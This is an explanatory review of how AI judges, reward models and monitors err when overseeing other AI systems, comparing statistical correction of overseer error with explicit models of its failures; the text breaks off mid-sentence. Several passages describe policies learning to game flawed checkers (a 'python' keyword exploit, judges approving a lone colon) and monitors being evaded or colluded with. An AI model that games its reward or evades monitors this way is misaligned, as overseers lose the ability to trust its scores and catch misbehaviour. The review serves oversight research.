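# Overseeing AI with AI: statistical correction of the overseer or explicit models of how it fails

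## How AI systems oversee other AI systems, and how overseers err

AI developers increasingly use one AI system to grade, train or watch another. People used to do most of this work and still do some of it, but human ratings are slow and expensive to collect at scale, and raters may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones on hard material. The overseer is the person or AI system whose judgments developers rely on. The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model being overseen. Overseers are often weaker than their policies, and all overseers make mistakes.

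Suppose a developer uses a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to check a larger model's mathematics solutions and keeps only those it accepts, some of which are wrong. Switching to a better checker may not help much. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement with fifteen models, each of which graded solutions from all fifteen without an answer key. When the solutions came from strong models, filtering raised the share of correct ones by about ten percentage points at best, whether the checker was Qwen2.5-7B or the much more capable GPT-4o.

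A checker's errors depend partly on the solutions it checks. Another checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves obviously, while a strong model that misses a case early on tends to carry the mistake forward consistently, so the result reads like a sound argument. The developer can either measure how often the checker accepts wrong solutions and discount its verdicts accordingly, or use the explanation that it accepts coherent reasoning from an early mistake, and build a check for such mistakes.

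### What overseers do

Overseers do three jobs, and the same mistake has different consequences in each. The first is estimating how good a model is. The developer wants a single number, such as the share of correct answers, so individual wrong verdicts do little harm if the average is right. The second is supplying a training signal. The overseer scores the policy's answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the policy can learn to give answers that the overseer wrongly scores highly. The third is raising an alarm when a working system misbehaves, where one missed case may be the only one that mattered. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) mentions benchmarks, the training of reward models, and content moderation among current uses of language-model judges, which are examples of the three jobs respectively.

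A judge is usually a general-purpose language model told to read a question and one or two answers and give a verdict. Judging is cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between 31 cents and $7.28 per thousand comparisons for five language models of 2026. They paid between 2 and 20 cents for a newer type of judge, the typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Judges that write out their reasoning often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. One source of error is that a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. On hard problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the judge had got the problem wrong in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution.

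A reward model is typically a language model modified to output a single score instead of text. Engineers train it on preferences from people or other models, then use its scores to train a policy. In one common algorithm, the policy writes several answers to the same question, the reward model scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. For mathematics and code, a program often replaces the reward model, comparing the final answer with a key or running the code against tests. These programs also make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects the kinds of mistakes they make from 58 studies.

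In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers to help a weak judge pick the right one. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one side. Debate did better on every task, but its advantage over a judge answering alone depended on the task.

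A monitor reads another AI system's actions or written reasoning and flags misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* distinguishes trusted monitoring, in which a weaker model that developers have reason to trust screens a stronger one, from untrusted monitoring, in which the monitor may be another copy of the model it screens. Monitors can also read a model's internal activations instead of its text. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a monitor works, because its failures may cluster in the episodes where the monitored system misbehaves. This can happen if that system has found a way to evade the monitor or if the two are colluding.

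### Counting the errors

A judge's verdict and the truth can combine in four ways.

| | The answer is good | The answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge accepts it** | True positive | False positive |
| **The judge rejects it** | False negative | True negative |

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, or true positives divided by the left-hand column total. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects, or true negatives divided by the right-hand column total. The false positive rate is the share of bad answers that it accepts, or one minus specificity. In the opening example, the checker's specificity was 0.68 against one policy and 0.17 against another, so its false positive rates were 32% and 83%. For a monitor, a "positive" verdict is an alarm, so the false positive rate, usually called the false alarm rate, is the share of harmless cases it flags.

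These rates matter because a judge's raw pass rate combines them. For example, two policies might each get 600 of 1,000 problems right, and a judge might accept 90% of the right answers from each. If the judge's specificity is 0.68 on the first policy, it passes 540 right answers and 128 wrong ones, or 67% of the total. If its specificity is 0.17 on the second, it passes 540 right answers and 332 wrong ones, or 87%. The pass rates then differ by twenty points even though the policies are equally good.

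Overseers also differ in whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Checkers of this kind reject correct answers mostly because of unexpected formatting. A language-model checker on the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Programs don't always err by rejecting or models by accepting, and the survey has counterexamples of both kinds. One reward model, for example, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

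### Random and systematic error

An overseer's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is good, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the question or the answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition for checkers used in training and notes that random error rates stay constant as training proceeds, whereas systematic ones can change because the policy may learn to trigger the error or to avoid it.

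Current judges make both kinds of error, and a simple test separates them. Lukassen and colleagues sent each judge the same comparison twice, then sent it again with one irrelevant feature changed. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when the comparison was identical, which is noise. If a judge changes more of its verdicts when the feature changes than when nothing does, the excess must come from the feature.

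Position is the best-known such feature. A judge with position bias picks the answer it sees first (or second) more often than the content warrants. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of answers in both orders to judges from four older open model families, and the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. Noise alone cannot explain this rate, because if a judge picks answer A with probability *p* regardless of order, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. The bias has almost vanished from recent language-model judges. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond noise for the 2026 models, compared with 37 and 21 for two models from 2024. All eight typed decision models still had the bias.

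Earlier studies found that judges favoured longer answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewards padding. In the same tests, all five 2026 language models penalise it, often by enough that they reject the better answer when it is the padded one. Subtracting the old length bonus from a current judge's scores would therefore make its bias worse.

The third example, a judge's preference for answers from its own model family, is harder to measure, because those answers may simply be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how the same family's answers did with different judges. Answers from all four families did better with a judge from their own family than with the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The more obvious comparison, of how one judge treats different families, had made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi hardly biased at all, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. No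 judge graded its own output. Part of the effect seems to come from familiarity, since judges could more easily predict text from their own family.

Random error averages out. Given enough verdicts, the accidental acceptances and rejections settle at stable rates, and one can allow for them. Much the same holds in training. Write ρ₊ for the false positive rate, ρ₋ for the share of good answers rejected, and *r*\* for the true reward, 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. If errors are random, the average reward an answer receives is

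ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) *r*\*.

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ρ₊ and leaves the true signal, shrunk by the factor in brackets, so the policy learns the right thing more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which shrinks the signal to a fifth. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With rewards flipped on 50% of questions, the signal is zero, and the model learned nothing. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, which the formula does not predict.

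Systematic error does not go away with more data. A judge that favours the first answer it sees will keep doing so however many comparisons it makes. Asking for a verdict in both orders removes this bias, but only someone who suspects that position matters will think of doing so, and pairs on which the two verdicts disagree have to be counted as ties.

Adding judges also helps little if they err on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding any number of similar judges would raise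 that to only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was 72% accurate, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions.

### Two positions

There are roughly two ways to handle an overseer's errors. The first, aggregate correction, treats the overseer as a black box. One measures how often it errs in each direction on a calibration set, which contains cases labelled by both the overseer and a trusted source, and adjusts its output by those rates. This does not require knowing why the errors happen. The second is to build a failure-mode model, which describes the conditions under which the overseer errs and in which direction, so that one can repair or guard against each failure. The two approaches differ on whether one must know why an overseer errs in order to rely on it.

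The opening example partly supports both approaches. A developer who measured the checker's specificity on the weak model's solutions and applied that figure to the strong model's would have been off by a factor of four. The developer could have anticipated the problem from the explanation about coherent mistakes, but would have needed a measurement to get the 17% figure.

Researchers seldom state the dispute in these terms, and few would describe themselves as taking a side, so one usually has to infer their positions from their methods. Egashira and colleagues come close to stating the case for explicit models of failure, arguing that a developer cannot tell from average error rates measured in advance whether a checker is good enough. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, but the reporting standard they propose still includes false positive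 and false negative rates, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Some work falls between the two positions. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) statistically corrects a judge's confidence within many groups of cases at once, including groups nobody has named, and also proves that naming a bias allows a tighter guarantee for it.

Two research agendas treat systematic overseer error as a distinct problem. Anthropic separates it from noise and from the cost of oversight, and considers it most challenging when the policy is smart enough to learn to exploit the errors. It compares this case to a student who learns to write answers that a less intelligent teacher will mark highly, even though the student knows they are flawed. Anthropic asks for techniques that use the stronger model's own abilities to build a better reward signal, and for testbeds to try them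 on. In the testbed it describes, the experimenter starts with a correct reward, adds systematic errors, and makes sure the student model understands them, for example by describing them in its instructions. The experimenter then trains the student model on the flawed reward, with or without a protective technique, and scores it against the correct reward. Unlike this experimenter, a developer with a real overseer does not know every error in the reward.

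The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has a comparable agenda, *Cognitive Science*, in its Alignment Project. It focuses on human overseers and attributes their systematic errors to causes including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. In *Confirmation bias*, for example, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that people who researched an AI system's answers online grew more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Some of the agenda's proposals, such as weighting raters by their confidence or pooling several raters, don't require a theory of why raters err, but others do, such as finding out when raters rely too much on an AI assistant. A companion agenda, UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, seeks reward models that resist exploitation.

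UK AISI's alignment team has also sketched a way to handle systematic human error without explaining it. The team proposes to assume that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions, rather than that their mistakes are unbiased. It would redesign debate to detect when the outcome could be reversed depending on which questions people get wrong, and to report uncertainty in those cases. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), also at the institute, are less hopeful about human review in general. They argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

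That argument concerns one of three threats, which call for different defences. The first is chance error, which has no pattern that a policy could exploit. The second is error found by training, where the policy comes across an exploitable pattern by accident and repeats it because it is rewarded. Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic checker accept any output containing the word "python", and Gupta and Joshi report that the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The third is error sought by an adversary, where a person or a hostile model deliberately looks for a weakness. The weakness can be very simple, and some language-model judges approve an answer consisting of a single colon.

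## The case for correcting the overseer statistically

A medical screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results differs from the share of people with the disease. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that uses only the test's two error rates, and epidemiologists have since used similar corrections to estimate how many people had COVID-19. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

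The main attraction of statistical correction is that nobody has to understand the judge. The error count includes every mistake on the calibration set, even those whose cause nobody has guessed. The procedure is the same for any judge, and a new judge can grade the old labelled answers, so changing judges requires no further human work. It can be harder to notice when an explanation has gone out of date. A developer who remeasured the error rates would have corrected for the recent reversal in judges' length bias even without noticing it. Unlike a list of known biases, the method also yields error bars.

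Few people argue that statistical correction is all an overseer needs. Lee and colleagues describe it as complementary to methods that improve the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closest to arguing that correction is enough in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, because they want guarantees that hold regardless of the judge's quality.

### Working back from the accepted share

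Let θ be the true share of good answers, which the developer wants to know, and let *p* be the share that the judge accepts. Write *q*₁ for the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ for its specificity. The judge accepts a fraction *q*₁ of the good answers and a fraction 1 − *q*₀ of the bad ones, so

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ) = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

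θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 accepts 600 of 1,000 answers. The corrected share of good answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. This matches the count, since the judge would accept 450 of 500 good answers and 150 of 500 bad ones, for a total of 600.

The raw figure of 60% was therefore ten points too high. With this judge, the raw figure is too high whenever fewer than 75% of the answers are good. Above 75% it is too low, because the judge then rejects more good answers than it accepts bad ones. Raw scores also understate differences between models. If two models truly differ by ten points, this judge's acceptance rates will differ by only six.

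The formula works only if its denominator is above zero, so the judge must be more likely to accept a good answer than a bad one. Statisticians call this denominator Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the two rates from a calibration set, and the error bars must allow for this. With *n* answers under test, and a calibration set of *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad answers, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

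[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*².

The first term is sampling error in the accepted share, and the other two are uncertainty about specificity and sensitivity. If the calibration set in the example has 100 good and 100 bad answers, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Treating the raw verdicts as true would give 57% to 63%, a much narrower interval that misses the true value. About three quarters of the variance in the corrected figure comes from the calibration set, so even unlimited judge verdicts would only shrink the margin of error from ten points to nine.

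Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which people label about ten good and ten bad answers, then dividing the remaining labels between the two groups according to which of the two rates contributes more uncertainty. They also extend the formula to graded scales, but this requires estimating an error rate for every pair of true and reported grades.

### Subtracting the average error

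Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a more direct route. Count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, and count a good answer as 1 and a bad one as 0. The judge's error on an answer is its verdict minus the truth. On average, the accepted share equals the true share plus the average error, so one can measure the average error on the calibration set and subtract it:

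θ = *p* − average of (verdict − truth) on the calibration set.

Suppose the same judge grades a calibration set of 200 answers, half of them good. It accepts 90 of the 100 good answers and 30 of the 100 bad ones, for a total of 120, or 60%. That is 20 more than the number of good answers, so its average error is 20/200, or ten points. Subtracting this from 60% gives the correct 50%.

Now suppose 75% of the calibration set is good. The judge accepts 135 of the 150 good answers and 15 of the 50 bad ones. It therefore accepts 150 answers, the same as the number of good ones, so its average error is zero and the PPI estimate is 60%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is still 50%, because sensitivity (135/150 = 0.9) and specificity (35/50 = 0.7) are unchanged.

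The methods differ in what they assume stays constant between the calibration set and the answers under test. PPI assumes that the judge's average error stays constant, but this error depends on the mix of good and bad answers. Rogan-Gladen assumes constant sensitivity and specificity. A third common method uses the shares of accepted and rejected answers in the calibration set that were good. Its estimate here is the worst, at 66%, because these shares also depend on the mix. Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations, where they held the true share of good answers at 50% and varied the share in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. Such mismatches are likely in practice, since people often assemble calibration sets to study a judge's errors and then keep them for years while the models under test improve.

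Rogan-Gladen has this advantage because it uses a small model of the judge, in which the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is good. All errors are then random in the sense defined in the previous section. So even this mechanical correction rests on an assumption about when the overseer errs, and that assumption can be false. In the previous section's example, the checker's specificity was 0.68 on a weak model's solutions and 0.17 on a strong model's, and it passed 87% of the strong model's solutions when only 60% were right. Correcting the 87% with the weak model's specificity gives 95%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. PPI, calibrated on a weak model that also gets 60% right, would give 80%.

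Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style may affect the judge differently in different datasets. They suggest measuring the rates separately for short and long answers, for example, an idea that later work on calibration within groups develops much further.

### Tests on simulated data and human votes

The correction works when its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated the judge from the example at 21 true accuracies between 0 and 100%, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at all 21 values. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the accuracy where the judge's two kinds of error cancel. The results held for other error rates and for 500 calibration answers.

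The next experiment used Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The task was to estimate how often each of six models wins, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the users' votes as the truth. In each of 100 trials, a random 10% of the pairs served as the calibration set. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

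Correction sometimes improved the ranking of the six models and sometimes made it worse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never produced the same ranking as the human votes, but the corrected scores did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, a better judge, the raw scores gave the right ranking in 86% of trials and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the correction removed a small bias but added a larger amount of noise. When 40% of the pairs were used for calibration, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the share of trials with the right ranking from 61% to 75%.

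### Whether the judge is worth having

A developer with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of those answers that people called good. In the running example, this gives a margin of about seven points, compared with ten for Rogan-Gladen, so using the judge made the estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction can beat human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, and its verdicts are free and unlimited, its accuracy must exceed about 85%. At 90% accuracy, the correction wins when the true share of good answers is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges against these conditions using Chatbot Arena votes, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. Individual votes are noisy, which probably makes every judge look less accurate than it is.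 On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

Chen and colleagues found that much of the problem lies with the formula. They proved that, when the calibration set is a random sample of the answers under test, PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. A refinement called PPI++ does better still. It starts from the share of good answers in the calibration set, then adjusts this by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the two sets:

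θ = (share good in calibration set) + λ(*p* on test set − *p* on calibration set).

The developer chooses λ to minimise the variance. If the judge is useless, the best λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. For yes-or-no verdicts, no method that relies on the same sampling assumption can do better in large samples.

The table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to 1,000 test answers and 200 randomly chosen calibration answers, where half of all answers are good.

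| Method | 95% margin, sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 | 95% margin, both 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.3 points | ±37.3 points |
| PPI | ±6.8 points | ±9.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 points | ±6.8 points |

With the better judge, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as 291 human labels would, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 91 extra labels. Unlimited verdicts would make the estimate only as precise as 320 human labels would.

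Rogan-Gladen does so badly here, and so well when the mix changes, because it takes the judge's error rates from the calibration set but does not use the number of good answers there. That number is most of what the developer wants to know if the two sets are alike, but it is misleading if they differ. Chen and colleagues assume that the sets are alike and leave the other case to future work, so their result does not contradict that of Lee and colleagues.

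They also tried the methods on recent Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, a tenth of which were used for calibration. Rogan-Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is most of the range from 0 to 100%. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should. However, the usual formula gives intervals 23 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human calibration votes alone, so neither judge seems to have contributed much. The judges' sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, closer to the 1 expected from guessing than to the 2 of a perfect judge.

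### Weak overseers

The right-hand column of the table matters most for scalable oversight, where the overseer may be much weaker than the policy. If a judge is 60% accurate on both good and bad answers, the denominator is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in the accepted share or the measured rates by five, and the variance by 25. In the example, the Rogan-Gladen interval for the share of good answers runs from 13% to 87%. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that Rogan-Gladen intervals for such a judge were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

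The wide interval shows how little information a judge that barely beats guessing provides, which is an advantage of aggregate correction over a raw score with no error bar. But no formula can add the missing information, so correction cannot replace a better judge. PPI++ avoids such wide intervals by relying on human labels for the answers under test, which the developer lacks if the policy's work is too hard for people to check.

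### Reusing labels across models

Human labels are expensive, and a developer who relies on them alone has to collect a new set for every new model. PPI and PPI++ generally require a new set each time too. With Rogan-Gladen, people can label one model's answers, and the developer can reuse the judge's measured rates for all later models. This saving is the best practical reason to accept Rogan-Gladen's wider intervals, but it depends on the rates staying the same from model to model.

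Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. The test estimated the difference in accuracy between two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind, which made the wrong conclusion look much stronger.

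Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For Mistral Large, *J* was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma. When the rates differ like this, shared calibration introduces a bias that is divided by *J*, so the bias is largest when the judge is weak. Changing the formula does not help, because Fiedler shows that any unbiased version of PPI++ with shared calibration reduces to Rogan-Gladen. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate calibration got the direction right but overstated the lead, putting it at about 15 points.

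In mathematics, Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration put Gemma 3 clearly behind, by 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other, although the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, with intervals for both, and making weaker claims when either looks bad. These checks gave no clear warning in mathematics, because the judges' *J* values were moderate and the differences between the two models' values could have been chance. The checks also require labelled answers from every model, which means doing some of the labelling that reuse was meant to avoid.

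Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Beyond Consensus* by pooling many judges. They asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had all 14 judge one another's feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. The judges were very lenient. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

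A simple majority vote still misjudged the share of valid feedback by up to 14.8 points for one of the six models. That fell to 4.8 points after the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts. Rejecting any item that at least four of the 14 judges rejected cut the largest error to 2.8 points.

Jain and colleagues then fitted all the judges at once. For each of the 196 pairs of a judge and a model, the share of feedback that the judge accepts should satisfy the equation behind Rogan-Gladen. That gives 196 observations and 42 unknowns, which are the 14 models' true shares of valid feedback and two rates for each judge. Good feedback and lenient judges both produce high acceptance rates, so the observations alone are not enough, and without human labels the fitted shares were off by up to 15.8 points. They therefore penalised solutions that departed from the human labels, giving the rate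 of rejecting invalid feedback ten times the weight of the rate of accepting valid feedback. With labels for one model's feedback, the method matched the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points.

The last figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one to test on, so the 1.2 points is an average of six single errors, while the 2.8 points for voting is the largest of six. Five of the six models also had nearly the same true share, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each model's share from the mean of the other five, without using any judge, would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression beats that, but the models were too similar to show whether the judges' rates would hold for a very different one. Jain and colleagues call the assumption of stable rates a strong one and note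 that a judge's ability to spot a mistake may depend on the kind of mistake and on which model made it. Training a model against the judge makes the assumption even less likely to hold, because the model's mistakes then change in response to the judge.

### Judging safety research

Developers hope to automate AI safety research, so they need overseers that can tell good research from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests this ability. Ten safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of these proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was confident after discussion had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

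The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, the lowest at about 41%. The 92 pairs are too few to distinguish 41% from guessing. A judge that was reliably worse than chance would be useful, since one could reverse its verdicts.

Suppose a laboratory wanted to use Fable 5 to estimate how often one automated researcher's proposals beat another's. If Fable 5's accuracy is 60% whichever proposal is better, *J* is 0.2, as in the example above. But with only 92 pairs, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 70%, even ignoring that many pairs share a proposal. *J* could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and at 0 the correction divides by zero.

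More labels would narrow the interval, but they would not show whether the labels are right. Rogan-Gladen and PPI both treat the human labels as the truth. In this test the labels are one expert's preferences, and before discussion other researchers agreed with such preferences only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about empirical matters, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 17% to someone misreading the proposal. A corrected judge would at best estimate what these experts prefer, and the correction would not remove any mistake they share.

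Improving the judge looks more promising here. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even when instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs. If a judge's overall accuracy rose from 60% to 77%, *J* would rise from 0.2 to 0.54, and the factor multiplying the variance would fall from 25 to about 3.4.

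### Single verdicts

Everything so far concerns averages. In the running example, the correction shows that 150 of the 600 accepted answers are bad but not which ones, so each accepted answer has the same 75% chance of being good. That is enough to compare models, but it helps little in deciding whether to act on a particular answer or whether a particular action by a working system is safe.

Judges that look reliable on average can be much less reliable on individual answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading judges score 32 models' answers to 100 tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. They were least consistent on the best answers, which suggests they may be less reliable for overseeing strong models.

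Applying the correction to each verdict separately also doesn't improve a training signal. The Rogan-Gladen formula adds a constant to each verdict and divides by another, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. If training compares each answer with its group's average, the policy would therefore learn the same things, at most at a different speed.

Identifying the wrong verdicts requires further information about the answers, which more judges may not provide. In the study by Jain and colleagues, all 14 judges accepted the same quarter or so of the invalid feedback, so no way of counting their votes could have identified those items.

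## The case for modelling the overseer's failures explicitly

Statistical correction cannot identify which accepted answers are bad, but an explanation of the judge's mistakes can help the developer find them and work out what to repair in the judge. If the judge tends to accept solutions that follow consistently from an early mistake, the developer can re-examine the first steps of every solution it accepts. The explanation may be false, but the developer can test it by planting early mistakes in correct solutions and counting how many the judge catches. If it is true, the judge should do worse on policies that write more coherently, including new ones not used for calibration.

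In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to making this argument in general terms. They object to treating a policy's exploitation of its reward model as a black-box problem to suppress, because the usual penalties work for one exploit, miss others and often fail when the task changes. Most other work in this section is narrower, modelling how overseers behave, how they form judgments, or what happens inside them.

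### Separating ability from strictness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have developed over some 70 years, assumes that a judge weighs a single quantity, the evidence that something is wrong with an answer. Bad answers produce more of this evidence on average, but some good answers produce more than some bad ones. The judge rejects an answer when the evidence passes a threshold. A judge can therefore do badly because it has trouble telling good answers from bad ones, or because its threshold is too strict or too lenient.

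Let *H* be the share of bad answers that the judge rejects, and *F* the share of good answers that it rejects, which are its false alarms. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.84) ≈ 1 and *z*(0.977) ≈ 2. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The first, *d*′, is the distance between typical good and bad answers as the judge perceives them, in units of their spread. The criterion *c* is the judge's threshold, measured from the midpoint between those typical answers. A negative *c* means the judge rejects answers readily.

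Here are three judges, each grading equal numbers of good and bad answers.

| Judge | Bad answers rejected | Good answers rejected | Accuracy | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 97.7% | 50% | 74% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| C | 74% | 26% | 74% | 1.3 | 0 |

Judges B and C have the same accuracy and the same Youden's *J*, 0.48. But B tells good answers from bad as well as A does and is just too strict, so loosening its criterion would raise its accuracy to 84%. The theory predicts that moving the criterion only halfway back, to −0.5, would make B reject 93% of bad answers and 31% of good ones. C needs replacing, because no change of criterion would help it. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, a popular measure of the chance that a judge ranks a random good answer above a random bad one. Two models with the same AUROC can have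 very different criteria and so need different fixes.

These predictions require *d*′ to stay the same when the threshold moves, and in language models it roughly does. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that changing the order of the answer options moved the threshold, *c*, by 0.78 on average but *d*′ by only 0.16. Across 72 comparisons between conditions meant to shift only the threshold, *d*′ changed by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, although in 28 of them the change was larger than chance would explain. The threshold depends on both the model and its prompt, so a developer who rewrites a judge's instructions has to measure it again.

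### How accounts of the work affect the overseer

AI agents often return an answer with a procedural trace, an account of the steps they claim to have taken. A detailed trace might make an overseer too trusting, or more suspicious because there are more claims to check. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used signal detection theory to find out which.

Five language models acted as overseers and checked restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, such as the best French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When it broke a requirement, the customer reviews supplied to the overseer always included one that exposed the problem. The researchers varied only the trace, which ranged from nothing to an eight-step account with a claimed re-examination of the broken requirement,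 and whether each review named the restaurant it described.

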